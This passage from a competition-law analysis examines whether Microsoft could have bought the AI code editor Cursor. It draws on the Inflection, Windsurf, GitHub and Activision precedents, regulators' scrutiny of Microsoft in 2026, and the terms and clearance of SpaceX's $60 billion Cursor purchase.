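| Germany (Bundeskartellamt) | Yes | Closed in November 2024 because Pi had too few German users |
| Brazil (CADE) | Yes | Cleared in July 2026 |
| United States (FTC) | No public finding | Inquiry reported in June 2024, no known result |

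No authority is known to have blocked the Inflection deal or attached conditions to it. But every authority that published a view on whether it was legally a merger treated it as one, so Microsoft could no longer count on avoiding review by hiring a startup's staff instead of buying its shares. The deal survived review because Inflection was small. The British and Brazilian regulators found that it would do little or no harm to competition, and the German regulator found that it had no jurisdiction because too few people used Inflection's chatbot, Pi.

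### The Windsurf deal

Windsurf, another AI code editor derived from VS Code, is a closer comparison with Cursor than Inflection is. OpenAI tried to buy it for about $3 billion in 2025, but the deal collapsed that July, reportedly in part because of Microsoft. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it rights to OpenAI's technology, which would have included Windsurf's after a purchase. OpenAI did not want the owner of GitHub Copilot, a competing product, to get Windsurf's technology, and it could not agree with Microsoft on an exception. These accounts came from unnamed people, and other problems may have contributed, but no account blamed a competition authority.

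Google then paid a reported $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology. It hired the chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the researchers, but took no stake in the company. Within days Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of Windsurf, including the editor, the brand and the customers.

Google got the people it wanted without waiting for approval, and launched its own AI code editor, Antigravity, four months later. This is the best argument that Microsoft could have done something similar with Cursor. Speed was valuable to Windsurf too, since Anthropic had cut off Windsurf's access to Claude while it was negotiating a sale. According to 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese account of Cursor's history, Cursor's managers had this in mind when they worried about their own dependence on Anthropic. A year-long merger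 review would have given Cursor's suppliers time to cut off its access too.

Google had an advantage over Microsoft because it did not own a leading coding assistant. Its deal also left Windsurf's product with an independent competitor. But at the same session in May 2026, CADE ordered an investigation into Google's deals with Windsurf and with Hume AI, another startup. The result is not yet known. CADE dropped a similar case about Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, partly because so much time had passed, but warned that this did not mean it would approve future deals of the same type.

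### Could Microsoft have done the same with Cursor?

A hire-and-license deal makes sense when a startup's people are worth much more to the buyer than its business. Microsoft had no use for Pi or its users, and Inflection had little revenue. Cursor had annualised revenue of $2.7 billion in March 2026, and its users were one of the main reasons to buy it.

Microsoft's reported payment for Inflection comes to about $9 million for each of Inflection's 70 or so employees. AP's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, which is about $86 million for each of the roughly 700 people 鲍 counts there. Even at $20 million each, hiring all of them would have cost Microsoft only $14 billion. Most of Cursor's value therefore lay in the business, which a hire-and-license deal would have left behind.

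Cursor's investors would have been hard to satisfy because they were discussing a valuation of more than $50 billion by mid-April. If the founders and most of the engineers had left, the remaining business would have lost value quickly because customers could easily switch to Claude Code or Codex. Investors would have wanted Microsoft to make up the loss. Microsoft could have paid tens of billions of dollars for a team and a shared licence, while competitors gained many of the customers.

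The structure would not have solved the antitrust problem in Europe either. The CMA cleared the Inflection deal because Pi put hardly any pressure on its competitors, but Cursor was putting heavy pressure on Copilot, as Microsoft's Jay Parikh had warned his deputies. The CMA could have counted Cursor's whole market share, as it did with Pi, and perhaps OpenAI's Codex's share too.

The structure would have helped Microsoft most in the United States. If the deal needed no advance notice, the team could have started at Microsoft within days, with no waiting period. The FTC or the Justice Department could still have investigated and sued afterwards, but they would have had to convince a judge that hiring people and licensing software amounted to acquiring assets. They would then have had to find a remedy, since no court can order engineers to go back to their former employer. But the FTC had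 already questioned Microsoft about one such deal, and a second one, perhaps 50 times as large and involving a direct competitor, would have provoked the agency.

Microsoft could have reduced the risk by hiring only the 20 or so researchers behind Composer and licensing their work. At $50 million each, they would have cost about $1 billion. Regulators would have had much less to object to, because Cursor would have kept its editor, its customers and most of its engineers. Microsoft would have gained people who could help it build its own models, but not the editor that developers preferred to Copilot. Cursor would also have had little reason to agree, because it was relying on those researchers to end its dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI.

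## How closely were regulators watching Microsoft in 2026?

Several authorities were already examining Microsoft when it considered buying Cursor, although none had announced an inquiry into coding tools. By 21 April 2026, the latest date Microsoft could have dropped the idea, a US investigation of its cloud and AI business had been running for almost 17 months. Regulators in the UK and the EU had also announced inquiries. Microsoft had two large earlier purchases as precedents, GitHub and Activision Blizzard, which regulators had treated very differently.

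### GitHub, approved in five weeks

Microsoft agreed on 4 June 2018 to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in shares, according to PYMNTS's *Commission Approval For Microsoft's $7.5 Billion Github Acquisition*. It notified the European Commission on 14 September, and the Commission approved the deal on 19 October without conditions or an in-depth review. The published decision, *Case M.8994* (2018), covers code editors as well as code hosting, so it gives some idea of how the Commission might have reviewed a purchase of Cursor.

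GitHub's EU sales were below €250 million, too low for an automatic review by the European Commission. Austria, Cyprus, Germany and the UK could each have reviewed Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, so Microsoft asked the Commission to handle it for all of them, and none objected. Microsoft might have made the same request for Cursor if at least three member states had been able to review that purchase. This would have avoided parallel reviews within the EU, but the UK has since left and would have run its own.

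In 2018, Microsoft had the code editor Visual Studio Code, and GitHub had Atom, which was free and open source. In survey data that Microsoft submitted, it had 20–30% of code editor users and GitHub had 10–20%, for a combined 30–40%. Those ranges imply a rise in the HHI of 400 to 800 points, enough to make the deal presumptively illegal under today's American guidelines. The Commission still approved the deal because developers could choose from many other editors and anyone could copy Atom's code and continue developing it if Microsoft stopped supporting it. GitHub retired Atom in December 2022.

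Microsoft could have used the first of these arguments for Cursor, but not the second, since Cursor's own code is not public. Regulators would also have worried about prices, because Cursor was a fast-growing business with paying customers. Prices hardly came up with the two free editors.

GitHub had 40–50% of code-hosting users and Microsoft had 5–10%. When the Commission asked customers where they would go if GitHub were unavailable, almost all named GitLab or Bitbucket, two independent services, and hardly anyone mentioned Microsoft's. The Commission concluded that Microsoft and GitHub were not close competitors despite their high combined share. Cursor's users would probably have given answers less helpful to Microsoft in 2026. Many might have named Claude Code first, but Copilot would surely have come up often.

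Some of the companies the European Commission consulted feared that Microsoft would use GitHub's popularity to promote its own developer tools, for example by making competing tools work less well with GitHub. The Commission found that Microsoft had neither the ability nor the incentive to do this. Developers said they would leave GitHub if they were unhappy with how Microsoft ran it, and Microsoft's internal documents contained no such plan. Even Google told the Commission that Microsoft was "fully committed to open source".

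Microsoft's competitors would have had a stronger case in 2026. They could have pointed out that Microsoft blocked its C and C++ extension in Cursor and other versions of VS Code in April 2025. This broke no promise to the Commission, which had approved the GitHub purchase without conditions, and the extension was not part of GitHub. But the block would have made it harder for Microsoft to rely on its good intentions a second time. Its internal documents would also have been less useful to it, because Jay Parikh had described Cursor as a threat.

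The Commission also asked whether Microsoft might keep GitHub's data from competitors. It noted that Microsoft had no concrete plans for records such as bug reports and proposed code changes, and it did not see what value they could bring. That view now looks mistaken, because GitHub launched Copilot three years later, and by 2026 both GitHub and SpaceX wanted records of developers' work for training AI. The Commission's other argument, that competitors could still copy the code in public projects through Git, has held up better. Git is the free software on which GitHub is built, and Microsoft does not control it.

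### Activision Blizzard, approved after 21 months

Microsoft announced in January 2022 that it would buy Activision Blizzard, the publisher of the *Call of Duty* games, for $69 billion (Tech.co, *FTC Launches Huge Scrutiny of Microsoft's Many Businesses*). The FTC tried to stop the deal but lost in federal court in July 2023 (ABC News, *FTC opens Microsoft antitrust investigation*). Microsoft completed the purchase that October.

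Microsoft still could not close the deal after its American victory, because the UK's CMA had blocked it in April 2023. The CMA was concerned about cloud gaming, in which players stream games from a distant server to their own devices. This was a small part of the games business, but the CMA thought it would grow and that Microsoft was already ahead. Microsoft restructured the deal so that Ubisoft, a French games company, would receive the cloud streaming rights to Activision's games outside Europe for 15 years. The CMA then approved the deal.

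Britain's regulator had held up Microsoft's purchase of Activision, a larger deal than Cursor would have been, for several months over the side issue of streaming rights. Microsoft could give up those rights and still own the studios and their games, but it had no comparable concession to offer for Cursor. Anyone at Microsoft who had worked on the Activision deal would have had good reason to expect trouble from regulators in London as well as Washington.

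The experience also suggests that a deal can survive a regulator's opposition. Microsoft faced lawsuits and a prohibition and still bought the company. But games studios keep much of their value over 21 months, whereas Cursor's market could change completely in that time.

### The FTC's investigation of Microsoft

The FTC opened a broad investigation of Microsoft in November 2024, after more than a year of informal interviews with the company's competitors and business partners, according to Fortune's *Microsoft faces broad antitrust investigation from U.S. FTC* (2024). The investigation covered cloud computing, software licensing, cybersecurity and AI. The FTC wanted to know whether Microsoft's everyday conduct was already breaking the law, which is a separate question from whether an acquisition would pass merger review.

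Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, started the investigation, and her successor, Andrew Ferguson, continued it. Fortune reported that his staff were still meeting companies to gather information in March 2025. The investigation intensified early in 2026, about two months before Microsoft decided not to buy Cursor. Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026), published on 13 February, reported that at least six of Microsoft's competitors had received new civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for information.

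The questions fell into three main areas:

- **Cloud licensing.** In 2019 Microsoft changed its terms in ways that allegedly made Windows, Office and other products more expensive or harder to run on competitors' cloud services.
- **Bundling.** The FTC asked how Microsoft adds AI, security and login software to Windows and Office. In the late 1990s the Justice Department sued Microsoft over a similar practice, building its Internet Explorer browser into Windows.
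- **AI.** About a third of the questions in the FTC's original demand to Microsoft concerned this business, including the cost of training models as far back as 2016 and its shortage of computing power.

The FTC's questions about AI are the most relevant to Cursor. According to Bloomberg, they reflected a concern that Microsoft had eliminated potential competition by cancelling some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. FTC officials also asked competitors about Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's models and its share of OpenAI's revenue, according to The Information. Buying Cursor would have raised a similar concern that Microsoft was paying for a startup's technology instead of competing with it. By April 2026, Microsoft could answer that it was building its own models again, as its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI allowed.

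None of the accounts mentions coding tools. Bloomberg names "Copilot" among the products under investigation, but Microsoft uses that name for several assistants, and questions about bundling with Windows and Office suggest the office assistant more than GitHub Copilot. So the investigation is weak evidence that the FTC had a view on AI code editors.

The FTC's investigation of Microsoft could have complicated a purchase. If the FTC had reviewed the deal, Microsoft would have had to give documents about its AI plans to an agency that was already looking for evidence against it. A company can reasonably want to avoid that even if it expects the merger to be approved.

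In the spring, the investigation was still far from a lawsuit. *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* (Feiner, 2026) reports that the demands generally ran to more than 15 pages and asked about the costs of entering Microsoft's markets, among other things. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, told Feiner that such information gathering usually happens early in an investigation. Microsoft said it was cooperating fully. The FTC has not since announced a lawsuit or an end to the investigation.

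### Lenient or unpredictable?

Gail Slater announced her departure as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division on 12 February 2026, the same week that Bloomberg described the FTC's new demands. She had held the post for less than a year. According to Goodwin, a senior deputy had left days earlier, and there were reports of friction between the division and the rest of the administration over particular cases. CBS News reported that Trump officials had forced Slater out. Omeed Assefi took over as acting head.

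The FTC was short of people too. It normally has five commissioners, but in early 2026 it had only Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans. In January the president nominated David MacNeil, who founded and runs a car accessories company, to fill one of the vacant seats.

Companies planning a merger had some reasons for optimism, including the agencies' renewed willingness to settle. On the day Slater announced her departure, a federal court in Texas struck down the longer merger notification form that the Biden administration had introduced. By March companies were using the older form again, although the agencies had begun asking which of the extra questions they should bring back.

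Hire-and-license deals were a partial exception. In December 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a $20 billion deal to license the startup Groq's technology and hire its leaders without a merger filing. Ferguson said in January that the FTC was examining whether companies had structured such deals to avoid notification, though he blamed their popularity partly on the previous administration's hostility to ordinary acquisitions. In February three senators urged both agencies to investigate. Microsoft's own deal with Inflection had already drawn regulators' attention.

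Goodwin described the first half of 2026 as "more navigable, but less predictable" for technology companies. It also warned that in politically sensitive industries, people outside the agencies might influence the outcome. That could help or harm a company depending on its ties to the White House, and a company planning for a year-long review could not be sure who would be in favour when it ended.

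The FTC's tied vote in July on IonQ's $1.8 billion purchase of the chip manufacturer SkyWater shows how much could depend on one person. Ferguson was concerned about competitors' confidential information. He also thought IonQ might deny competitors SkyWater's services or offer them worse terms, and he wanted it to accept rules on its conduct. Meador thought the deal might even help competition and would not agree to the rules. On 31 July the FTC ended the waiting period early so that the companies could close the deal.

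The two commissioners disagreed less than their tied vote suggests. According to WilmerHale, both thought it would be unwise to sue to block the merger outright. Both also referred to the Trump administration's policy on quantum computing, though merger decisions don't usually discuss such policy. Ferguson argued that his conditions would protect American dominance in the field, and Meador cited the government's investment in it as one reason not to worry about competitors' access to chips.

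Microsoft could have made a similar argument about American leadership in AI and hoped for a tie, but it could not have known in April how the IonQ vote would go. Counting on a tie over Cursor would also have been unwise, because a review would probably have lasted into 2027, and MacNeil or someone else might have joined the commission by then. The IonQ case was also about a supplier and its customers, and two commissioners who disagreed about that could easily have agreed about a merger of direct competitors.

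The American agencies were more lenient than they had been under Biden, but also harder to predict. The leniency mattered more for most buyers, whose deals were going through. Microsoft had less reason to feel safe, because the FTC was investigating it and Cursor competed directly with one of its products. But its chances in the United States were almost certainly better in April 2026 than when it bought Activision, and it had won the case over that deal. The American agencies therefore do little to explain why people at Microsoft would have been sure that the purchase could not get past regulators.

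### The UK and the EU

The CMA and the European Commission took most of their new steps against Microsoft after it had dropped Cursor, so those steps cannot have caused its decision. But Microsoft knew they were coming, because both authorities had announced their plans beforehand.

| Authority | Public by 21 April 2026 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UK (CMA) | 31 March: announces an investigation of Microsoft's business software, to begin in May | 14 May: opens it; 16 October: proposes special regulation of Microsoft; 13 February 2027: deadline for a decision |
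| European Commission | 18 November 2025: opens investigations into whether Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services should count as gatekeepers | 25 June: takes the preliminary view that they should; 8 December: designates both |

The UK investigation could lead the CMA to give Microsoft strategic market status. The CMA can give this status to a company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a strategically important position there. The CMA can then set rules for the company's conduct and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide sales for breaking them. The status is not a finding that the company has done anything wrong.

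When the CMA announced the investigation on 31 March, it cited Microsoft's licensing terms for competing clouds and the spread of AI assistants through office software. It had found in 2025 that Microsoft and Amazon both had significant market power in cloud services. Also on 31 March, it welcomed steps by both companies to make it cheaper and easier to use more than one cloud, and said it would review their progress in six months. Microsoft was therefore trying to satisfy the CMA about its cloud services, and was about to face the new investigation, while it was considering buying Cursor. A $50 billion bid for a competitor would have been awkwardly timed, though nobody at Microsoft is reported to have raised this.

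The investigation does not directly cover coding tools. The CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft's business software ecosystem* (2026), published for comment in May, lists five product groups: office software, Windows for personal computers, Windows for servers, databases and security software. The investigation includes Copilot features in programs such as Word and Excel, but GitHub and VS Code are not among the main products. In June an anonymous provider of AI services urged the CMA to assess Microsoft's business products as one system, which it described as including developer tools. The CMA kept the same five groups in its proposed decision in October.

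The CMA has also become more interested in AI since the spring. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, reported that the regulator plans to examine whether other AI providers can compete with Microsoft's Copilot on equal terms. Microsoft opposes the designation, arguing that customers choose its products for their value and that commercial success does not prove entrenched market power, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Google, which competes with Microsoft in cloud services and office software, supports the proposal.

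If the CMA designates Microsoft in February 2027, the company will have to report certain acquisitions to it in advance. This duty would have made little difference to a purchase of Cursor agreed in April 2026, even though the deal might still have been awaiting approval in February, because the CMA could already have reviewed it under its ordinary powers.

The EU's cloud investigations had even less to do with Cursor. Gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act must follow rules that make it easier for customers to switch services and move their data. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, reported that Microsoft and Amazon now have six months to bring their cloud services into compliance. PYMNTS's *Amazon and Microsoft Cloud Businesses Could Face Greater EU Regulation* (2026) had reported the Commission's preliminary view in June. The rules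 would affect how Microsoft sells Azure, but they do not restrict which companies it can buy.

An older part of the same law was more relevant. It requires gatekeepers to inform the Commission before they buy any digital company, however low its European sales. Microsoft, a gatekeeper since 2023, would have had to report a purchase of Cursor in advance. The Commission passes this information on to national authorities, so those with the power to review the deal would also have known about it.

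Microsoft had already faced other antitrust disputes in Europe. In September 2024 the German competition authority decided that the company was of "paramount significance" across markets, which gave the authority extra powers to prohibit certain conduct. In 2025 Microsoft made binding commitments to the European Commission to sell its office software at a lower price without the Teams messaging program. Unlike the cloud investigations, these measures were in place or under discussion for most of 2025, so they are consistent with The Information's report that Microsoft executives hesitated over Cursor that year because of EU antitrust concerns. The cloud investigations could have contributed to that hesitation only if the executives were still discussing Cursor in late November.

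## How did SpaceX buy Cursor, and what does its clearance show?

SpaceX obtained an option to buy Cursor on 19 April 2026. On 16 June, four days after its own shares began trading, it announced that it had used the option and signed a merger agreement. The $60 billion purchase closed 59 days later, on 14 August. Competition authorities had allowed it, although people inside Microsoft had expected them to block Microsoft from buying Cursor. Most of the difference comes from what each buyer already owned.

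### An option and a supply of chips

A call option gave SpaceX the right, but not the obligation, to buy all of Cursor for $60 billion in SpaceX shares. The option was exclusive, so Cursor could not sell itself to anyone else while SpaceX decided. SpaceX was about to list on the stock market and could delay the purchase until its shares had a market price. In May it planned to wait until 30 days after the listing, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026), but it acted much sooner.

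The companies also signed a compute agreement on 19 April. SpaceX would supply Cursor with AI chips, and the two would work together to improve existing models, including SpaceX's Grok, and possibly develop new ones.

SpaceX and Cursor had been preparing for at least two weeks. SpaceX's *Form 8-K* (2026), which contains the merger agreement, mentions a confidentiality agreement of 6 April and a sample price calculation that assumes a closing date of 10 April. SpaceX was therefore probably studying Cursor's records while Cursor was discussing its $2 billion funding round with investors, and perhaps while Microsoft was still considering buying it. Microsoft may not have known about this competition, which left it less time than it might have expected.

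SpaceX would have owed Cursor $10 billion if it had decided not to buy the company. In April Bloomberg described this sum as payment for the companies' work together, and in May Bloomberg Law called it a breakup fee. Both descriptions were partly right, because SpaceX's prospectus divided the sum into $1.5 billion for giving up the option and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement. SpaceX would also have owed both amounts if Cursor had ended the option agreement because SpaceX had seriously breached it.

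Tully (2026), in *A single new sentence in SpaceX's amended IPO filing*, thought the cost of cancelling made a purchase highly likely, and the arithmetic supports this. Paying the $10 billion fee to give up the option made financial sense only if SpaceX thought Cursor was worth less than $50 billion, since buying it for $60 billion would then have lost more than the fee. Investors had been ready to value Cursor at about $50 billion without SpaceX's chips.

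### The terms of the merger

The merger agreement added a smaller reverse termination fee, which SpaceX would owe Cursor if competition authorities stopped the deal.

| What ended the deal | Termination fee | Deferred services fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX gave up the option or seriously broke the option agreement | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Antitrust law prevented the merger | $0.6 billion | $3.4 billion | $4 billion |
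| SpaceX broke the merger agreement or refused to close | $1.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $10 billion |

*SpaceX exercises option to buy Cursor for USD60b* (Durán, 2026) reported the $10 billion and $4 billion totals in June. Cursor could have collected only one. If SpaceX had refused to close, Cursor could instead have asked a court to order SpaceX to complete the purchase.

The companies allowed plenty of time for an antitrust review. Either could abandon the merger if it had not closed by 13 March 2027, 270 days after signing. If only antitrust approval was missing, either company could extend the deadline by 90 days, and then only SpaceX could add another 90. The latest possible deadline was 9 September 2027, almost 15 months after signing.

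During that time, the agreement barred Cursor from seeking other offers or discussing a sale with anyone else, and gave it 48 hours to tell SpaceX about any approach. The ban also covered licences of Cursor's important technology, so it would have ruled out a hire-and-license deal with Microsoft as well as a full purchase. SpaceX also tried to keep the staff. Some employees who owned Cursor shares signed "revest" agreements, under which people normally lose part of their shares if they leave too soon.

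### What SpaceX paid

The price was fixed in dollars, and the number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before closing. This protected Cursor's shareholders against a fall in SpaceX's shares. Fortune (2026) reported in early August that the shares had dropped roughly 50% from their peak of $211. $60 billion would have equalled about 284 million shares at the peak price and twice as many at half that price.

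SpaceX issued about 389.29 million shares to Cursor's shareholders, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026). At the deal's $60 billion price, that works out to about $154 a share, but SpaceX's shares stood at $136.20 on the day the deal closed, after rising about 3.6%, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* (2026). At that market price, the new shares were worth about $53 billion.

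Employees' share awards probably account for most of the gap. The agreement spread the $60 billion over Cursor's fully diluted capital, which includes employees' unexercised options, and provided for such awards to become SpaceX awards. The $60 billion is therefore a valuation of the whole company, and SpaceX issued less than that in shares at closing. The deal diluted SpaceX's existing shareholders only slightly, since the new shares equalled about 3% of those SpaceX had after its listing, compared with the 3.5% or so that Tully had expected.

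Durán, citing Bloomberg, puts Cursor's annualised revenue at $3 billion in late April, so SpaceX agreed to pay about 20 times that amount. Sacra's estimate of $4 billion for May therefore looks high, because Cursor would have had to grow by a third in about a month.

### A review of less than two months

SpaceX and Cursor had to submit their Hart-Scott-Rodino filing within 20 business days of signing, which put the deadline in mid-July. These filings are confidential, and neither the date of this one nor the end of its waiting period is public. SatNews wrote that reviews by "Federal trade authorities" were nearly complete on 7 August, but it named no source.

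The contract required the companies to close the deal within four business days of meeting the last condition, unless they agreed otherwise, so the last approval probably came between 10 and 14 August. A 30-day waiting period that began in mid-July would have ended at that time.

American regulators therefore almost certainly did not issue a second request, which would have taken the companies months to answer. The companies hardly had time even to withdraw the filing and resubmit it.

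Australia also reviewed the purchase. Since 1 January 2026, buyers have had to notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) of deals above certain thresholds, according to its *About mergers and acquisitions registers*. They cannot complete those deals until the ACCC clears them, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Six months in* (2026). MLex's *SpaceX-Anysphere deal to be reviewed by Australia antitrust regulator* (2026) reported that the ACCC announced its review on 1 July and accepted comments for a week.

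The first phase of an Australian review takes up to 30 business days, and a more detailed second phase can add 90, according to Norton Rose Fulbright, another law firm. Thirty business days from 1 July ended on 12 August, two days before the deal closed. The ACCC very likely cleared the deal in the first phase, because a full second phase would have lasted until December.

Other countries may have reviewed the deal too. The merger agreement required antitrust approvals from a list of jurisdictions before closing, but SpaceX did not publish the list. Any authority on that list must have finished its review by 14 August, unless the companies waived the condition.

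### Separate companies until closing

A buyer may not start running a company before merger review is over. Lawyers call a breach of this rule gun-jumping. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act bars a buyer from taking control of the target during the waiting period. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, applies until the deal closes, so competitors that plan to merge still may not agree on prices, divide up customers or swap sensitive commercial information without safeguards. These rules are meant to keep both companies able to compete if regulators stop the merger.

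In May James Burnham, the general counsel of SpaceX's AI business, xAI, sent its staff guidelines telling them to limit contact with Cursor's employees to what the technical partnership required, according to people cited in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (2026). SpaceX had not yet exercised its option, but the warning was sensible because xAI had its own coding product and its engineers were already working with a company it might soon own.

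The rule lets a buyer protect what it has agreed to pay for. Between signing and closing, Cursor needed SpaceX's consent to borrow money, enter a new line of business or hire anyone on a base salary above $500,000. SpaceX could not withhold consent unreasonably, and if it did not object within five business days, Cursor could go ahead. For the review, the companies could mark sensitive documents as viewable only by outside lawyers.

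Cursor also needed SpaceX's consent to buy another company for $5 million or more, unless it had agreed to the purchase before June. On 13 August, the day before the SpaceX deal closed, Cursor announced that a company called Firetiger had joined it. The Next Web took this as a sign that Cursor would still make its own deals under the new arrangement. But SpaceX may well have had to approve the purchase, so it is weak evidence of Cursor's independence.

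The partnership gave SpaceX some of the benefits of a merger early. In July, during the review, SpaceX released Grok 4.5, a model aimed partly at coding, which The Next Web describes as a joint product with Cursor. Companies may work together like this if the project makes sense without a merger and they otherwise keep their businesses apart. SpaceX and Cursor had a separate contract for the project, and Cursor was receiving chips it badly needed.

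### What the clearance implies for Microsoft

SpaceX and Cursor competed only slightly. The ACCC described xAI's product, Grok Build, as a coding tool for subscribers to Grok and the social network X. SpaceX's AI business had won few corporate customers and had gone through job cuts and restructurings, according to Verdict (2026). Republic World's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Anysphere In $60 Billion Deal* also described xAI as lagging behind its rivals in coding.

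Microsoft's Copilot was the most widely used coding assistant in January 2026. Based on the JetBrains survey, merging it with Cursor would have raised the HHI, a measure of market concentration, by an estimated 1,450 points or so. If Grok Build had 2% of use, which is only an assumption, merging it with Cursor would have added about 85 points, less than the 100-point increase at which American regulators begin to presume harm.

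SpaceX's clearance is therefore almost no evidence of whether regulators would have accepted the overlap between Copilot and Cursor. American agencies let most reported deals through by letting the waiting period expire, and they also don't publish their reasons when they do this. Letting the period expire doesn't mean they have ruled that the deal is lawful, let alone that a similar one would be.

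The clearance does make some other objections to a Microsoft purchase look weaker. Regulators evidently had no fundamental objection to a very large technology company buying Cursor, one of the fastest-growing AI startups. Investors had valued SpaceX at more than $2 trillion when it listed, and it was paying $60 billion for Cursor.

Vertical concerns did not lead to a long American investigation either. SpaceX rented computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, whose coding agents competed with Cursor. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* puts these contracts at roughly $26 billion a year and notes their 90-day termination clauses. SpaceX could in theory have used these contracts to pressure Cursor's competitors. It also had a reason to promote Grok within Cursor over models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

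If those concerns did not hold up SpaceX's purchase, similar ones about Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would probably not have stopped Microsoft. But the clearance doesn't show whether Microsoft's control of GitHub and Visual Studio Code would have been an obstacle, because SpaceX owned nothing comparable.

SpaceX's interest would have weakened one argument Microsoft could have made in court, that Cursor needed Microsoft's money and chips. The government could have replied that SpaceX offered both and sold no leading coding assistant.

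### Who carried the risk of a refusal

A failed merger can badly damage the company that was for sale. Employees leave, customers hesitate, and the company spends months unable to raise money or take another offer. The buyer usually loses much less. A reverse termination fee moves part of this risk to the buyer and gives it a reason to offer concessions or fight in court if regulators object.

Cursor's $4 billion fee was twice what it had planned to raise from investors in April and more than the $2.7 billion in cash it had at the end of its financial year. SpaceX also agreed to pay all the fees for antitrust filings. SpaceX could have refused to close if Cursor had suffered a "material adverse effect", but the agreement excluded antitrust remedies from that term. SpaceX therefore could not have refused on those grounds if regulators had demanded, for example, that Cursor give up part of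 its business.

Cursor still bore some of the risk. It could have waited up to 15 months under SpaceX's restrictions and then received only a payment worth less than 7% of the sale price. The option did not reduce that risk, since SpaceX still needed clearance to complete the purchase. It mainly gave SpaceX time, and the $10 billion fee compensated Cursor for granting the option.

Microsoft could easily have paid the same fees, since $10 billion was about 13% of its cash and short-term investments. But the same promise from Microsoft would have been worth less to Cursor, because regulators were more likely to block a Microsoft deal.

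Suppose, as an invented example, that a failed merger would have made Cursor worth $15 billion less, and that the chance of failure was 5% with SpaceX and 30% with Microsoft. A $4 billion fee would have reduced the loss from a failed merger to $11 billion, so Cursor's expected loss would have been about $0.6 billion with SpaceX and $3.3 billion with Microsoft. To protect Cursor equally well, Microsoft would have had to promise a fee of about $13 billion or raise its price by almost $4 billion. The price increase would have had to exceed the difference in expected losses because Cursor's shareholders would have received it only if the deal closed. Microsoft could have afforded either, but a company already unsure about the deal might not have wanted to pay more.

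Microsoft would also have faced legal risks that money could not remove. An exclusive option could have let it keep one of Copilot's strongest competitors off the market for months without buying it, and regulators might have challenged that arrangement under the Sherman Act. A joint project to improve coding models would also have been riskier for Microsoft than for SpaceX. Burnham's limits on contact protected a small competitor working with a large one, while Microsoft's lawyers would have had to keep two of the leading products separate.

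Microsoft was also short of chips, so it would have struggled to give Cursor as much computing power during the review as SpaceX did. A Microsoft deal would have meant a longer wait for Cursor and a greater chance of ending up without a buyer. No report mentions whether Microsoft considered an option to buy Cursor or a reverse termination fee.

### Cursor as part of SpaceX

Cursor kept its name and its product after the sale. On the day the sale closed, Cursor wrote that access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (AI chips) would let it offer customers better models at lower cost. It pointed to Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early example of what it could build with SpaceX.

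It had good reason to promise lower prices. The Next Web reported that Cursor's price rises had driven some business customers to open-source programs that send coding work to cheaper models, with some claiming savings of 97%. SpaceX has its own chips, so it can run Cursor's models without paying another company's profit margin. But it gives up the rent that companies such as Anthropic would pay for those chips.

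According to Fortune (2026), SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said in August that Cursor and new cloud contracts had put annualised revenue of $100 billion by December within reach. At its late-April pace of $3 billion a year, Cursor would contribute only 3% of that. This is about $750 million a quarter, which would have added almost 30% to SpaceX's second-quarter AI revenue of $2.6 billion.

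Two weeks after the closing, OpenAI reportedly withdrew its models from Cursor. Cursor had always let developers choose among competing suppliers' models, and losing one of the largest suppliers made it more dependent on Grok, its own Composer models and its remaining suppliers. The chips from SpaceX may help it replace OpenAI's models. As of December 2026, the latest revenue figure for Cursor is Sacra's estimate for May, which predates both the sale and OpenAI's withdrawal.

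## What did Microsoft do after it dropped Cursor?

Microsoft turned to its own coding models. It released the first on 2 June 2026, six weeks after SpaceX announced its option on Cursor, and by mid-November it had released four for GitHub Copilot. It also kept talking to startups. Reuters described its search for AI companies in May, but no resulting purchase is publicly known.

### Inception and its unusual language models

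Inception, the startup Microsoft was talking to in May, develops language models. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, Aditya Grover of UCLA and Volodymyr Kuleshov of Cornell founded it in 2024, according to IT之家's *消息称英伟达将豪掷逾5亿美元，收购“比ChatGPT更快的AI”公司Inception* (2026). Menlo Ventures led a $50 million funding round in November 2025, which the venture funds of Microsoft and Nvidia joined, according to *Inception Raises $50M in Funding*.

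Microsoft's fund, M12, already owned a stake in Inception when Microsoft began negotiating with the startup. Three people told Reuters that SpaceX had also courted Inception, so the two companies were again looking at the same startup. Inception had hired a bank to help it negotiate, and one person familiar with the company said it wanted more than $1 billion.

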